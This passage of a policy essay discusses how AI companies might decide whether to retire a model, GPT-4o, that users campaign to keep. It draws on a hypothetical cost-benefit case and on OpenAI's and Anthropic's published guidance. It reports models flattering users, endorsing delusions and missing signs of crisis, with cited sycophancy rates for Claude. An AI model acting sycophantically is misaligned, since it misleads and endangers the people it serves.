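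The result also depends on how much value Wren places on avoiding a severe harm, which is a moral judgment. At $500,000 per harm, the break-even rate would double to 24 per 100,000 and Wren could keep the model for everyone. Some people would object to any dollar value, since 20 people would be harmed for the convenience of the rest, although societies make similar trades when they allow alcohol and fast cars.

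The calculation deliberately leaves out subscription income. If all 100,000 users paid $20 a month and canceled when Wren retired the model, Wren would lose $24 million a year. That is three times the net harm of keeping the model for everyone, so a company that considered only its own finances would keep it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written about flattery

Both companies publish documents on how their models should behave. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values. It wants its models to carry out what people intend, keep harm low, be honest and open, leave people in control of their own choices, and show care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents these values as a way to help models use good judgment in unfamiliar situations. In the new guidance, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*,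 OpenAI criticizes both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that decides privately what a user "really" wants. If someone is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret it, but should then leave the decision to them.

OpenAI's commitment against flattery has limits. When the company explained the Spec in March 2026, it listed avoiding sycophancy among the defaults that users can override, not among the hard rules. It also promised to optimize responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", which is worthwhile, although OpenAI decides which time is beneficial.

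Anthropic's standard is closer to what a company needs when it judges a campaign. Askell and colleagues write that Claude should not be sycophantic or encourage people to rely on it when this isn't in their genuine interest. They accept the kind of reliance "a person would endorse on reflection". Claude can give people emotional support while showing that it cares whether they have other sources of it. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, but they also call paternalism and moralizing disrespectful.

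Both documents are mainly about conversations, so a company has to extend them to decisions about retiring a model. Applying Anthropic's test would mean asking whether users would still want a model after learning about its risks and spending some time without it. GPT-4o's defenders could fairly answer that they had already reflected and still wanted it. The company can find out by asking again after a few months and including people who never joined the campaign. Neither document settles the question, and Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with difficult cases.

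The models also don't always behave as the documents describe. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic reported sycophantic behavior in 38 percent of conversations in which people asked Claude for guidance about spirituality, and in 25 percent of those about relationships. Users can seldom check the advice they get on these subjects.

### Safety limits fixed in advance

A company should publish the safety results a model must achieve to remain available, and should do so before anyone campaigns for a particular model. OpenAI has promised to let personality problems block a launch, and it should apply the same rule when deciding whether to keep or restore an old model.

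The timing of a minimum compliance rate matters because almost any minimum chosen after the test results are known will favor one side. On a set of tests covering the whole Model Spec, OpenAI found that GPT-4o complied 72 percent of the time, compared with 82 to 89 percent for GPT-5 and later models. A minimum of 80 percent would rule GPT-4o out and a minimum of 70 percent would let it stay, so anyone who proposes either number now already knows the outcome.

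Overall compliance would be a poor limit because good formatting could offset dangerous flattery in the score. OpenAI also judged the older model partly by newer policies, though it says this had a small effect on the scores. It would be better to set separate limits for endorsing delusions and for missing signs of crisis, and to test both over long conversations. A company should be free to revise these limits if they prove wrong, but it should announce the change and not apply it to a dispute already under way.

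### Finding out who benefits and who is harmed

Surveying a random sample of current and former users is the best way to address selection bias in campaigns, whose participants choose to take part. Some people will not reply to the survey, but the company will at least know how many it asked.

Samples are good for measuring benefits, dependence and common harms, but nearly useless for counting rare disasters. If Wren surveyed 5,000 users, it would expect to find one severe harm at its estimated rate and 0.6 at the break-even rate, too few to tell the two rates apart. Wren would have to look for cases among all its users and compare the number with how many people used each model and for how long.

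To weigh user campaigns, AI companies should hear from people who were harmed and from their relatives. Federation of American Scientists researchers recommended that the FDA assign staff to identify the public comments that matter most for its decisions. An AI company could do the same with complaints, but its staff will struggle to interview people who may sue the company or whom its lawyers have told it not to contact. An outside group would get better evidence if users or their families consented to give it access to the relevant conversations.

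Disclosure of funding is easier but solves a smaller problem. Kanter and Mankowitz found that the FDA's disclosure form for committee members gives about 2 percent of its space to the section covering ties to sponsor-funded groups, under the vague heading "Other Involvements". They recommend more explicit questions and want the FDA to publish the waivers it grants to members whose ties might make them appear biased. The FDA issues these waivers at 27 percent of meetings and has never posted them. An AI company should ask campaign groups who pays them and publish its own payments to such groups, which would have exposed OpenAI's role in the child-safety coalition earlier.

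### Notice, restricted access and published reasons

Software engineers already have a routine for retiring code that other people depend on. Yasmin and colleagues (2020), whom Wu cites, recommend marking part of an interface as outdated, warning its users, telling them about alternatives and removing it only later. OpenAI gave users no such warning when it retired GPT-4o in August 2025. Wu notes that the company asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the launch of GPT-5.

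If a model is dangerous, longer notice of its removal can be worse than shorter notice. Suppose that two months' notice would halve the cost of removal for Wren's users, saving them $2.5 million. During those months the old model would do about $2.2 million more harm than good, so the notice would be barely worth giving. With a third month, the harm would exceed the savings unless the extra time reduced the cost of removal further. Wren could limit the harm by closing the model to new users on the first day. A company should be able to skip the notice in an emergency, as OpenAI did with the flattering update, but it should then say what the emergency is.

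Restricted access suits a model that greatly helps some people and endangers others whom the company can identify. Reasonable conditions would include a reliable age check, a plain warning, and a transfer to a safer model during a crisis, with a label on every reply from the safer model. Existing customers should not get access automatically, because long use can indicate dependence as well as benefit. When a company can't identify the people at risk, it should retire the model and preserve its weights, as Anthropic has promised to do.

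Whatever it decides, the company should publish its reasons, including the evidence on harm, the expected loss of revenue and the name of the responsible executive. Companies will resist this, partly because plaintiffs could quote the document in court. But a company that cites only low usage when it retires a model encourages campaigners to respond with more signatures, when the dispute may really be about safety. The company should also give a review date and say what result would change its decision. Wren, for example, could promise to end restricted access if it found more than nine extra severe harms among the 80,000 remaining users in a year.
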